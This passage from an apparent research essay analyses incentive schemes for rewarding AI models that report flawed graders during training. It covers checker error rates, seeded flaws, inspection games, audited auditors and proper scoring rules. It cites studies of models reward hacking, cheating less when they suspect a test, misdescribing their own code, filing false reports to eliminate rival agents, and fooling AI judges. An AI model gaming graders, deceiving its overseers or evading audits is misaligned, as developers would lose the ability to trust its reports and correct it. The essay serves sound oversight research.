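Finding graders that are certainly sound may be the difficult part. Rajan found loopholes even in a benchmark that engineers had carefully cleaned up. If a developer wrongly believes a grader is sound, it will penalize true reports of the grader's flaws, which will discourage the model from making them. The developer should therefore at least briefly check the evidence in such a report before refuting it. Very simple tasks with exhaustive tests would be safer, but a model might learn to recognize them.

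Planted flaws can also penalize honest mistakes. A model that misunderstood moto might write a patch that removes too much, and the weak tests would pass it. The penalty L should apply only to flaws that a model is unlikely to use by accident, such as a readable file of expected answers. For other flaws, it would be safer to count the attempt as a fail without a further penalty. But with L = 0, E in the example would be 0.71, so R would have to be higher.

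### Whether a model can tell

All these figures assume that planted flaws look like natural ones. If a model recognizes some planted flaws, it can report those and exploit the rest. The table uses the same collection, with 5% natural flaws, 2% planted ones and L = 1. The chance of getting caught applies only to the flaws the model still exploits.

| Planted flaws the model recognizes | Chance that an exploit gets caught (a) | Value of silent exploitation (E) |
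|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Half | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| All | 0 | 1 |

Training also encourages a model to learn to distinguish natural flaws from planted ones, because the same behavior earns 1 on a natural flaw and −1 on a planted one. With R = 0.5, a model that could always tell them apart would earn (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/7 = 0.86 per flawed task, compared with 0.5 for reporting everything.

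Current models probably look for signs of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of the episodes of one such examination, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

This figure is limited evidence against seeded tasks, because seeding fails only if the model is more likely to suspect a test when a flaw is planted than when it is natural. A model that suspected a trap behind every flaw would treat both kinds alike, and seeding would work very well. The figure also measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which is different from concluding that it was. Since every episode examined was a test, the figure doesn't show how often the model would suspect one elsewhere.

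*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short LessWrong post, gives more direct evidence. In a test environment with a planted shortcut, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the model cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

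If a model exploited planted flaws only 7/34 as often as natural ones, then in the running example a would fall from 0.29 to 0.08 and E would rise from 0.43 to 0.85. This estimate is pessimistic, because no developer would label its seeded tasks. Still, the post reports that Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the environments built to catch cheating but did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have an exploitable grader. That pattern would be worrying if it held generally, but the comparison covers only one ordinary task, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

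The same post reports that some of Fable 5.2's attempts looked so honest that the graders seemed to have flagged them by mistake, but the model had described its solutions as using different numbers from the ones in its code. Software that looks for exploitation of a planted flaw should therefore test the submitted program and ignore the model's account of it.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring made a large difference, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models also did worse in the evaluations than in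 real use.

For seeded tasks, this suggests that hiding the purpose of the test matters more than hiding that there is one. A model in training can safely assume that every task is scored, but it shouldn't be able to guess that a particular flaw was planted to see whether it will cheat. A file named "answers" in an otherwise tidy folder would be a poor choice because it would be easier to recognize as a trap than a missing test condition.

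The developer could get realistic seeds by reusing real flaws. When a report reveals a flaw in a grader, the developer could leave a few copies of the task unrepaired and write a separate test that detects the exploit. These seeds would need replacing occasionally, since a model that encounters the same few tasks repeatedly may memorize which ones bring a penalty. They would also favor the kinds of flaw that models already report, so the developer would learn little about the kinds they don't report.

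Random audits can test whether the disguise is working. Suppose the model exploits 7% of the planted flaws, but audits of ordinary tasks suggest that it exploits 30% of the natural ones. In that case, the planted flaws are either easier to recognize or harder to exploit, and the developer shouldn't use the 2/7 formula to set R. This comparison requires enough audits to find a reasonable number of natural exploits. If 1% of silent passes are exploits and auditors recognize them all, 500 audits would find about five.

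## Checkers that make mistakes or stop checking

A person or AI model checking reports will sometimes make mistakes. Let s be the chance that a check confirms a true report, and f the chance that it confirms a false one. A perfect checker has s = 1 and f = 0, and one that decides by tossing a fair coin has s = f = 0.5.

### How accurate a checker has to be

Under pay on confirmation, where an unchecked report earns 0, a true report earns on average

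q × (sR − (1 − s)K)

and a false one earns

q × (fR − (1 − f)K).

The hardest case is a task that the model can't solve honestly, so that p = 0. If the grader is flawed, a true report has to earn at least E, the value of silent exploitation, which requires

R ≥ (E/q + (1 − s)K)/s.

If the grader is sound, an honest attempt earns 0, so a false report must not earn more than 0. This requires

R ≤ (1 − f)K/f.

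Some R meets both conditions only if the lower limit is no higher than the upper one. Multiplying both limits by sf and canceling the terms they share leaves fE/q ≤ (s − f)K. So s has to exceed f, and the penalty has to satisfy

K ≥ fE/(q(s − f)).

With s = 0.9, f = 0.1, q = 0.2, E = 1 and K = 1, the reward must be at least (5 + 0.1)/0.9 = 5.7 and at most 0.9/0.1 = 9. At R = 7, for example, a true report earns 1.24 on average and a false one loses 0.04. The table shows what happens as the checker confirms more false reports. The lowest workable R is 5.7 in every row, so with K = 1 no reward works once f is above 0.15.

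| Chance of confirming a false report (f) | Highest safe R when K = 1 | Smallest K that allows any R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.25 |

Checking more reports helps. If the developer checks half of the reports instead of a fifth, the lowest R in the example falls to 2.3 and the smallest K to 0.25. Auditing silent episodes also helps, because it lowers E.

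A less accurate checker needs larger stakes, R + K, under either payment rule. Under both pay on confirmation and pay unless refuted, a true report earns q(s − f)(R + K) more than a false one, and on a hopeless task this difference has to be at least E. In the example, R + K must be at least 1/(0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25. Pay on confirmation can reach this with R = 5.625 and K = 0.625, and pay unless refuted with R = 1.125 and K = 5.125.

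Researchers have measured error rates like these for AI judges in other tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that one model checking answers to mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A stricter model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow the policies they are given, two researchers and an AI judge separately decided whether agents had broken a rule. The judge caught 38 of the 42 violations that the researchers agreed on, but it also reported violations in 121 of the 165 cases where they saw none.

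The table treats each judge as if it were checking reports about graders, with q = 0.2 and E = 1.

| Judge | s | f | Smallest K | R at that K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge of mathematics answers | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 8.3 |
| Lenient judge of mathematics answers | 0.84 | 0.34 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Judge of policy violations | 0.90 | 0.73 | 21 | 7.8 |

The strict judge needs by far the smallest penalty, even though it would refute almost 40% of the true reports it checked. A low f matters much more than a high s for keeping the penalty small. The strict judge's f may be higher in practice, though, because the wrong answers in that test were right answers that someone had deliberately corrupted, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

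A developer could also keep a poor checker and raise the penalty. Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, studied devices that sometimes miss a lie, such as a location tracker with a measurement error. They found that large enough fines can make up for a low chance of detection, though they doubted that anyone could enforce fines of that size. Their device never fines an honest person, whereas a checker with s = 0.9 refutes one true report in ten. With K = 20 and the other numbers from the first example, R has to be at least 7.8. Out of 100 true reports, the model would then earn 7.8 for 18, lose 20 for two, and earn nothing for the other 80. The average reward is high enough, but a model might learn a lot from the two penalties.

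A committee of AI judges helps less than one might expect because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, two judges that each confirm 30% of false reports would both confirm 9% of them, and nine such judges would all confirm only about one in 50,000. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models carry about two effective votes, so the f of a nine-judge committee is probably much closer to 9% than to one in 50,000.

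### When the model learns what the checker accepts

The error rate f depends on the false reports as well as the checker. A developer might measure f = 0.1 before training and find it much higher a month later, because training rewards whichever false reports the checker accepts.

Suppose that R = 7 and K = 1, and that 95% of the model's false reports are in an ordinary style, of which the checker confirms 5%. The rest are in a more persuasive style, of which it confirms 90%. Overall, f is about 0.09, and a checked false report loses 0.26 on average. But a checked false report in the persuasive style gains 6.2 on average, while one in the ordinary style loses 0.6. Training makes the persuasive style more common, and f climbs toward 0.9. At these values of R and K, false reports on hopeless tasks gain reward on average once f passes K/(R + K) = 0.125. The developer therefore needs f to be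 low for every kind of false report the model might write, not just on average.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, observed this in AI judges of mathematics answers, some of which accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. They trained a small language model against several such judges, keeping each judge fixed throughout. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 worthless patterns and how often the model produced them. They call the product of these two rates exposure, which is the rate at which a pattern earns rewards at the start of training.

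The model learned to exploit a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, though in six of them the judge accepted a different pattern more readily. So a developer who looks only for a checker's worst weakness may fix one that the model would never have found and miss a milder one that it often finds. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and each time the model then exploited a different one.

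Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. When nearly every other attempt in a group fails, a single accepted fake scores far above the group's average, and the resulting update is about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. The same would presumably be true of false reports, which are already most tempting on hard tasks.

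However, the original model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it on data containing them. In runs without this initial training, the model exploited nothing within 300 training steps. False reports may appear without such training, because the developer invites the model to write reports and some will be wrong.

Larger agents find weaknesses in judges too. *Gaia2* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents and reports using its verifier to reward an agent in training. The agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the AI judge inside the verifier and led it to accept wrong results. An extra check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

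One defense is to have a second model argue against each report before the judge rules. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. The trained model quickly learned to fool the judge when it worked alone, but the judge stayed accurate throughout training when a critic argued against the answers. The researchers warn that the critic also learns from the judge's decisions and may learn to fool the judge too, unless the training keeps the two sides in balance. A critic of reports might learn to persuade the judge to reject true ones, which would lower s.

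A developer can also monitor f directly by seeding tasks whose graders are known to be sound, since every confirmed report on such a task is a mistake by the checker. It takes several hundred checked false reports to distinguish an f of 10% from one of 12.5%, so the developer would have to seed these tasks fairly often or choose values of R and K that leave more room for error.

### Evidence that a model can withhold but not forge

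Much of the difficulty in checking reports comes from judging whether they are convincing. The speaker in a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) said that models readily claim to have broken into a program without demonstrating it. The speaker recommended checking for the result, such as a crash that anyone can reproduce. A report about a grader can likewise include a demonstration.

The simplest way to demonstrate a flaw in a grader is with a wrong submission that passes, such as the earlier moto patch that raises an error on every removal. A sound grader passes no wrong submissions, so a model could invent a flaw only by submitting a correct patch and arguing that it is wrong. The checker then has to decide only whether one particular patch is wrong, rather than whether the grader is flawed in general.

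The proposals to reward reports suggest two refinements. In one, the model hands in two short submissions that differ by only a few lines. Both should obviously fail, but one passes. For moto, both patches would leave the program unable to remove a permission, but only one would raise the error that the tests check for. The comparison shows which lines fool the grader, and a checker can see whether they match the explanation in the report. The checker still needs judgment, because a model could submit a correct patch and a copy with one line broken, and claim that both are wrong. That is hard to do if both submissions have to be obviously inadequate.

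The other refinement is to give the report's instructions to a weaker model. If the instructions describe a real exploit, the weaker model should score much higher on randomly selected tasks with them than without them. This test takes few resources and is mostly automatic. But good programming advice would also raise the weaker model's score, so the model must also classify the instructions as an exploit. A stronger version uses a task that nobody could pass honestly, so any pass must come from the exploit.

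Economists have a theory of evidence like this. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents whose possible claims depend on the truth, so they can't tell some lies. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the idea to AI systems. In their framework, an agent can hide what it knows or can do but can't fake knowledge or abilities it lacks. For instance, a model that is good at programming can do badly on a test on purpose, but one that is bad at it can't choose to do well.

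If reports about graders worked this way, f would be 0. False reports would no longer limit how large R could be, and the developer wouldn't need a penalty. R would only have to be large enough to keep the model from withholding what it knew, though the developer would still have to consider how a large R affects the search for flaws.

*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) extends Green and Laffont's model to tests that an agent passes with some probability, and assumes that any agent can fail a test on purpose. A designer can then reserve a prize for agents who can pass, but not for agents who can't, because those who can pass would fail deliberately to get it. Similarly, a developer can reward a model for demonstrating a flaw, but a reward for searching and finding nothing would also go to a model that had found a flaw and hidden it for later use.

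Green and Laffont also worked out when a developer can ask for the truth and get it. This can fail when the checker misses small exaggerations but catches large ones. Suppose a model can describe a flaw as minor, moderate or major, and the checker overlooks an exaggeration of one step but not two. The developer wants to reward only reports of moderate and major flaws. If claims of a moderate flaw earn the reward, models that found minor flaws will make them. If only claims of a major flaw earn it, the right models get the reward, but those that found moderate flaws have to exaggerate. No rule rewards the right models while everyone tells the truth. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that Green and Laffont's condition for honest reporting may be too restrictive, and look at schemes that work without it. But a developer trying to teach honesty would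 not want a scheme that depends on exaggeration, and would do better to ask for a demonstration of the flaw than for a rating of its severity.

How close a demonstration comes to proof depends on the flaw.

| Flaw | What the model can demonstrate | What the checker still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model can read the expected answers | A copy of the hidden file | Almost nothing |
| The tests accept wrong work | A submission that passes | Whether the submission is wrong |
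| The tests contradict the task description | The two passages that conflict | Whether they really conflict |
| The tests reject right work | A submission that fails | Whether the submission is right |
| The task is impossible | Usually nothing | Whether a solution exists |

The first kind is the easiest to prove and one of the most serious. A model that can read a file or reach a network that should be closed to it can demonstrate that access, and ordinary security software can confirm it without an AI judge.

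In the second and fourth rows, the checker needs some other way of telling right work from wrong. A stricter set of tests can often do this, but it may have gaps of its own. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which searches graders for flaws by comparing them with stricter ones, notes that its strict version only stands in for the truth and doesn't prove that an answer is correct. On the real moto task, the model could have shown that a sensible patch failed. To prove that the wording of the error message was to blame, it would have needed a second patch with the expected wording, but it had no way of knowing that wording.

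The last row is the most worrying because a model stuck on an impossible task has the most reason to cheat and gains the least from being honest. A large reward for unproven claims of impossibility would be dangerous for the reasons given earlier, so these tasks probably need a small reward, careful checking, or both.

Evidence that a model could forge still helps if forging it is costly enough, as with the bankruptcy claims described earlier. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes an AI agent that has to justify its proposals to an auditor, and counts the effort of preparing a misleading justification against the gain from it. (The condition printed in the paper adds the extra effort, but the paper's own payoffs imply subtracting it.) In the first example, with R = 7 and K = 1 but f raised to 0.2, a false report gains 0.2 × (1.4 − 0.8) = 0.12 on average. If the effort of preparing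 the false evidence outweighs that 0.12, the false report still leaves the model worse off. Most training doesn't count effort against the model, though, unless the developer penalizes long answers. The model would mostly lose reward through failed attempts at forging, which the checker refutes.

### False reports against competitors

In the reporting experiments described earlier, models had nothing to gain from a false report. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied agents that could benefit from one. They placed groups of agents in three simulated markets, where the agents competed to write popular advertisements, give the better chatbot answer, or catch fish from a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the market's rules. Under the simplest arrangement, a reported agent was immediately removed from the game.

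Half of the agents in each group were copies of a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. That training did not cover reports or competitors, and the agents were instructed to follow the rules. The copies still filed many false reports in the advertising and chatbot markets, and some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate rivals. Well-behaved agents were thrown out nearly as fast as badly behaved ones.

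In the fishing market, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to self-interest. An agent gains when any rival advertiser is removed, honest or not, but in a shared lake it gains most when those who overfish are removed. If they are right, the accuracy of reports depended on what agents gained by reporting, as all the calculations here assume.

The researchers then compared several ways of handling reports. Each score in the table measures how well a method removed rule-breakers while sparing the other agents. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random. The last column covers chatbot agents explicitly instructed to misuse reports, and the other columns cover the badly trained agents.

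| What happens to a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing | Chatbots told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks it | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| A small AI model checks it | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Same, and a rejected report removes its author | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Its weight depends on the author's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

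Permanently removing an agent after one rejected report is like setting a very large K. This worked extremely well against agents that lied constantly, but it did worse than chance among the chatbots in the second column, because well-behaved agents also made mistakes and the checker made more.

The last rule was among the best two in 11 of the 12 situations the researchers tried. Each agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. A confirmed report raises it to 3/4. If false reports count three times as much as true ones, the first false report lowers it from 2/3 to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. An agent can recover from one mistake, but its reliability keeps falling if it mixes true and false reports.

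This doesn't transfer directly to training, where one model writes all the reports and the developer can't stop listening to it. But the developer could keep a separate record for each kind of complaint. For example, if checks had refuted several recent claims that a test was too strict, the developer could check more of those claims and raise the penalty K for them, while leaving it low for other reports. Honest mistakes would then bring only small penalties unless the model kept repeating them.

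### Why a checker might stop checking

Everything so far assumes that checks happen at the planned rate. But if the scheme works, nearly all reports will be true. When reports earned nothing, 99.4% of them named a real defect. On reports like those, a checker that earned 1 for each false report it refuted and lost 0.1 for each check would have a net loss of about 0.09 per check. If its rewards shaped its behavior, it would stop checking, and the model could then start inventing flaws.

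Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Agarwal and colleagues, who applied the economics of crime to language models, also analyze what happens when the auditor is a model in training. Each side's best choice depends on the other's. Leaving reports aside, suppose that an honest attempt passes 70% of the time, that an exploit always passes unless an audit catches it, and that an audited exploit never escapes. Exploitation earns 1 − a(1 + L) on average, and honest work earns 0.7. The two are equal when

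a = 0.3/(1 + L).

The auditor examines episodes without knowing which ones contain exploits. Suppose it gains 1 point for each exploit it catches and loses 0.1 points for each audit. If a share x of the episodes contain exploits, an audit yields x − 0.1 points on average, so the auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when x = 10%.

These two numbers are the only pair at which neither side gains by changing. If more than 10% of episodes were exploits, every audit would be worthwhile, so the auditor would examine every episode and exploitation would no longer be worthwhile. If fewer than 10% were, the auditor would examine none, and exploitation would become worthwhile again. Economists call this a mixed equilibrium because each side mixes its two choices in fixed proportions.

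| Penalty for a caught exploit (L) | Auditor's reward for a catch | Episodes audited | Episodes that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 6% | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 15% | 5% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 4 cuts the audit rate by four fifths but doesn't reduce exploitation, because the auditor audits less often until exploitation is as attractive as it was before. Reducing exploitation requires changing the auditor's rewards. Doubling its reward for a catch halves the share of exploits, while deducting an extra 0.1 for each audit that finds nothing would raise the share from 10% to (0.1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 18%.

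Political scientists call the first result the paradox of penalties. According to Agarwal and colleagues, laboratory experiments only partly confirm it. Inspectors do inspect less when penalties are higher, but offenders respond to the penalties more than the theory predicts. Models in training may not settle at the equilibrium either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that nothing pushes the two sides toward it, so auditing and misconduct could keep rising and falling in response to each other.

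### An auditor in training

To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards while the models learn. They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open programming model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program for each task or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, saw the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Training alternated between the two for 80 rounds.

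Before each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards. Some encouraged the solver to decline, for example, and others encouraged the auditor to speak up. The controller favored sets that had recently scored well on a separate scale, which gave 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a caught mistake, 0.1 for a refusal to answer and −1 for an uncaught mistake.

The researchers compared this with three baselines, and measured how often the solver submitted a wrong program, which they call hallucination.

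| Training method | Wrong programs at the end, as a share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Controller changes the rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, default set | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The solver started at 61.9%, and the baselines hardly changed that. The controller's result was 52% lower than the best baseline's. On a separate benchmark, it was 32% lower than the result with the fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

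Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer, and it chose fairly well when to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer the tasks it had declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all tasks. But on the separate benchmark, it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the model trained with rewards of 0 or 1. The main comparison also used only one run of each method.

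With the default rewards, the auditor did stop checking. Partway through training, it was staying silent on 99.7% of the programs. Agarwal and colleagues explain this as an inspection game, in which correct programs became so common that auditing was no longer worthwhile. That can't be the full explanation, because about 60% of the solver's samples on new tasks were still wrong at the end of training. The default rewards gave the auditor 1 for a catch but took away 2 for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, so a small model that often wrote bad tests might have learned to stay silent however many bugs there were.

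It isn't clear that the controller succeeded by finding better rewards. By the end, its estimates for the eight reward sets were almost the same, and it ranked the default set third, even though that set on its own led to one of the worst results. Regularly changing the rewards may instead have kept the auditor from settling into silence. None of the comparisons included the simplest alternative, an auditor that had to examine a fixed share of programs.

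### Fixing the checking rate in code

A tax office can announce that it will audit 15% of returns, but once taxpayers report honestly, it would rather spend the money elsewhere. If taxpayers expect this, the announcement doesn't deter them from cheating. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer can commit to a rule. This is often a strong assumption for a human institution, but a developer can come close by having software choose the episodes to audit.

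Suppose that, in the inspection game, a random number generator selects 16% of silent episodes and the auditor has to examine every selected episode. With L = 1, exploitation then earns 1 − 0.16 × 2 = 0.68, less than the 0.7 from honest work. The model has no reason to exploit, and this remains true when exploits become rare, because the auditor doesn't decide whether to audit. Penalties also become useful again. With L = 4, auditing 7% of silent episodes is enough to make exploitation earn less than honest work, whereas the auditor who chose freely at that penalty allowed 10% of episodes to be exploits.

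Agarwal and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. The auditor flags suspicious answers, and a more expensive judge examines every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. Software selects the random share after the solver's answer and the auditor's decision about flagging it are final, and keeps the selection hidden from both models. If the auditor never flags anything, the random review will soon expose one of the solver's mistakes, and the developer can then penalize the auditor.

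The random reviews also help estimate how many exploits the auditor misses. If the judge examines 5% of 1,000 unflagged answers and finds two exploits, each represents about 20, so there are probably around 40 in total. That estimate is rough, since finding one more or one fewer exploit would change it by 20, and it includes any mistakes the judge makes.

A fixed rate guarantees that checks take place, but not that they are careful. An auditor in training could glance at each episode and approve it. One remedy, which Agarwal and colleagues trace to earlier work on monitoring employees, is to test the auditor with planted violations. Suppose that only 2% of silent episodes contain natural exploits. If an auditor earns 1 per catch and loses 0.1 for the effort of each careful audit, being careful would lower its total reward. Adding about nine planted exploits for every 100 ordinary episodes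 would raise the share to just over 10% and make careful audits worthwhile. The developer could give the checker of reports invented complaints about sound graders for the same purpose.

The developer could instead leave the checker untrained. With no rewards to respond to, it would not learn to stop checking, but it would be the kind of fixed judge that the model in Lyu and colleagues' experiment learned to fool. Demonstrations that software can run avoid much of this difficulty, because each check takes almost no effort. The developer can then check every report and would save little by stopping.

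Where checks remain expensive, people may decide to stop checking. At a 16% audit rate, a developer would audit 128 of every 800 silent episodes, and if the scheme were working, nearly all of those audits would find nothing. Someone trying to save money could reasonably question the need for them and lower the rate. The model wouldn't be told about the change, but exploits would start to earn more reward than honest work, and later training updates would favor them.

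## Asking for a probability instead of a flag

The calculations so far assume that the model knows whether the grader is flawed, but often it will only suspect a flaw. A test that requires an odd error message may be a mistake, or it may follow a convention that the model hasn't noticed. Let m be the probability that the model assigns to the grader being flawed.

### How sure a model has to be

Suppose the developer checks every report and the checks are always right. A report earns R with probability m and loses K otherwise, so on average it earns

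mR − (1 − m)K.

If the model's best alternative is worth A, a report earns at least as much when

m ≥ (A + K)/(R + K).

With R = 1.1 and K = 1, a model with no chance of passing (A = 0) gains by reporting once it is 48% sure of the flaw. If an honest attempt would pass half the time (A = 0.5), it has to be 71% sure.

The same rule applies to models that can decline to answer a question. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, consider a test where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and no answer earns 0. To maximize its average score, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They call this Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Reporting a flaw corresponds to answering and K/R to λ, so K/R = 0.91 again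 gives a threshold of 48%.

A developer can therefore use K to set how confident a model should be before it reports. On hopeless tasks, the threshold is 50% when the penalty equals the reward and 90% when the penalty is nine times the reward.

### When the alternative is to try the exploit

The value of the alternative may also depend on whether the flaw is real. A model that suspects the moto tests never remove an existing permission could submit the crude patch that raises an error on every removal. If the suspicion is right, the patch earns E on average. If it is wrong, the patch fails and earns 0. A report does at least as well when mR − (1 − m)K ≥ mE, or

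m ≥ K/(R − E + K).

With R = 1.1, E = 1 and K = 1, the model has to be 91% sure the flaw is real before reporting it has a higher expected reward than exploiting it. At 70%, it earns 0.7 on average by trying the exploit and only 0.7 × 1.1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.47 by reporting. A penalty meant to stop false reports pushes an unsure model to exploit the flaw silently, because the penalty applies to mistaken reports but not to failed exploits.

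Models may often be in this position. In Gomez's experiment, which used only flawed graders, 85.8% of the concerns that models mentioned only in reasoning or comments matched the real defect. For a model with that much confidence, reporting has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt that passes half the time, but a lower one than trying the exploit.

The table shows how sure a model has to be before a report beats the exploit.

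| Reward for a report, compared with exploitation | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R exceeds E by 0.1 | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| R exceeds E by 0.5 | 17% | 67% | 89% |
| R exceeds E by 1 | 9% | 50% | 80% |

Only the difference between R and E matters here. If audits lower E to 0.6 and the developer then lowers R to 0.7, a model that is certain of the flaw still reports it, but an unsure one has as much incentive to use the exploit as before. To get reports from models that are 50% sure, R has to exceed E by K. If K = 1 and R is no higher than the reward for a pass, audits have to bring E down to 0, for example by catching a fifth of exploits with L = 4.

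A small K also helps, but on hopeless tasks K = 0.1 requires the developer to check 92% of reports. Checking fewer reports lowers the confidence at which an unsure model will report. Under pay unless refuted, a false report loses q(R + K) − R on average, which replaces K in both thresholds. With q = 0.6 and K = 1, this loss is only 0.16. The model then reports at 13% confidence if it has no other way to earn anything, and at 62% if it could try the exploit instead.

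So the average loss from a false report should be only slightly above zero. With a loss that small, the model will make more weak reports. Nearly nine in ten reports made at 13% confidence would be false, and a flag looks the same whether the model is 13% or 99% sure.

Letting the model test its suspicion would avoid some of this. If it can run a trial submission through a copy of the grader, with no effect on its score, it will often become nearly certain one way or the other before it has to choose. A trial works for loose tests but can't show whether a strict test is a mistake or a real requirement.

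### Scores that reward an honest probability

The developer could instead ask for m itself, but would need a way to get an honest number. Weather forecasting had the same problem. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters might "hedge" by predicting whatever suited the scoring system instead of what they expected. He proposed scoring them on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. He added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his scores are twice those below, which count the event only once.

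Let r be the probability that the model states, and let the outcome be 1 if the grader turns out to be flawed and 0 if it is sound. The loss is (r − 1)² in the first case and r² in the second. A model that believes the flaw has probability m expects to lose

m(1 − r)² + (1 − m)r² = (r − m)² + m(1 − m).

The last term doesn't depend on r, so the model can reduce only (r − m)². This is 0 when r = m and positive otherwise, so the model's single best choice is to report honestly.

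With m = 0.7, a model that honestly states 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The expected loss rises to 0.30 if the model states 1, and to 0.25 if it cautiously states 0.5.

A scoring rule is proper if the honest statement scores at least as well on average as any other, and strictly proper if it scores better than every other. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the absolute difference between r and the outcome, a model with m = 0.7 would lose 0.42 on average by stating 0.7 but only 0.30 by stating 1, so training would teach it to exaggerate.

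Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe all the strictly proper rules, building on work Leonard Savage published in 1971. For the Brier score, plotting an honest model's average score against its belief m gives a bowl-shaped curve, at 0 when the model is certain and at −0.25 when m is 0.5. The average score for making any fixed statement is a straight line that touches the curve where m equals the stated value. The line for stating 1 rises from −1 at m = 0 to 0 at m = 1. At m = 0.7, this line is at −0.30 and the curve is at −0.21. Because the curve bends upward everywhere, each line stays below it except where they touch, so stating anything other than m always lowers the average score. Any upward-bending curve gives a strictly proper rule in the same way.

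In this picture, a flag also offers the model two lines, one for reporting and one for the alternative, and the model takes whichever is higher. This is proper but not strictly proper, because the choice reveals only which side of the threshold the model is on. Asking for a probability is like offering a hundred flags with thresholds from 1% to 100% and letting the model raise as many as it likes. If the flag with threshold t earns 1 − t for a real flaw and loses t for a false one, a model with m = 0.7 raises the flags with thresholds up to 70%. As the flags get closer together, the average reward approaches half the Brier score, plus an amount that depends only on whether the grader is flawed.

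Another common choice, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but a model that states a 0.99 probability that a sound grader is flawed loses 4.6, and one that states a probability of 1 loses an infinite amount. The loss under the Brier score is never more than 1, which seems safer when the checker may be wrong.

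A strictly proper score rewards the model for stating the probability it believes, but that belief may be inaccurate. In Brier's results for 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more. A developer who finds the same pattern can treat a stated 0.9 as 0.5 when deciding which graders to examine, while training continues to reward better estimates.

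### Scoring a sample of the reports

The developer doesn't have to check every grader. If software selects each episode for checking with probability q, regardless of what the model states, and leaves the rest unscored, the expected loss is q times the earlier formula. Honesty therefore still minimizes it for any q above 0, as in the explanation game that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, but a smaller q weakens the incentive. With q = 0.1, the model's expected loss is only 0.009 higher if it states 1 than if it states an honest 0.7, so the developer might multiply the scores by 10 to compensate.

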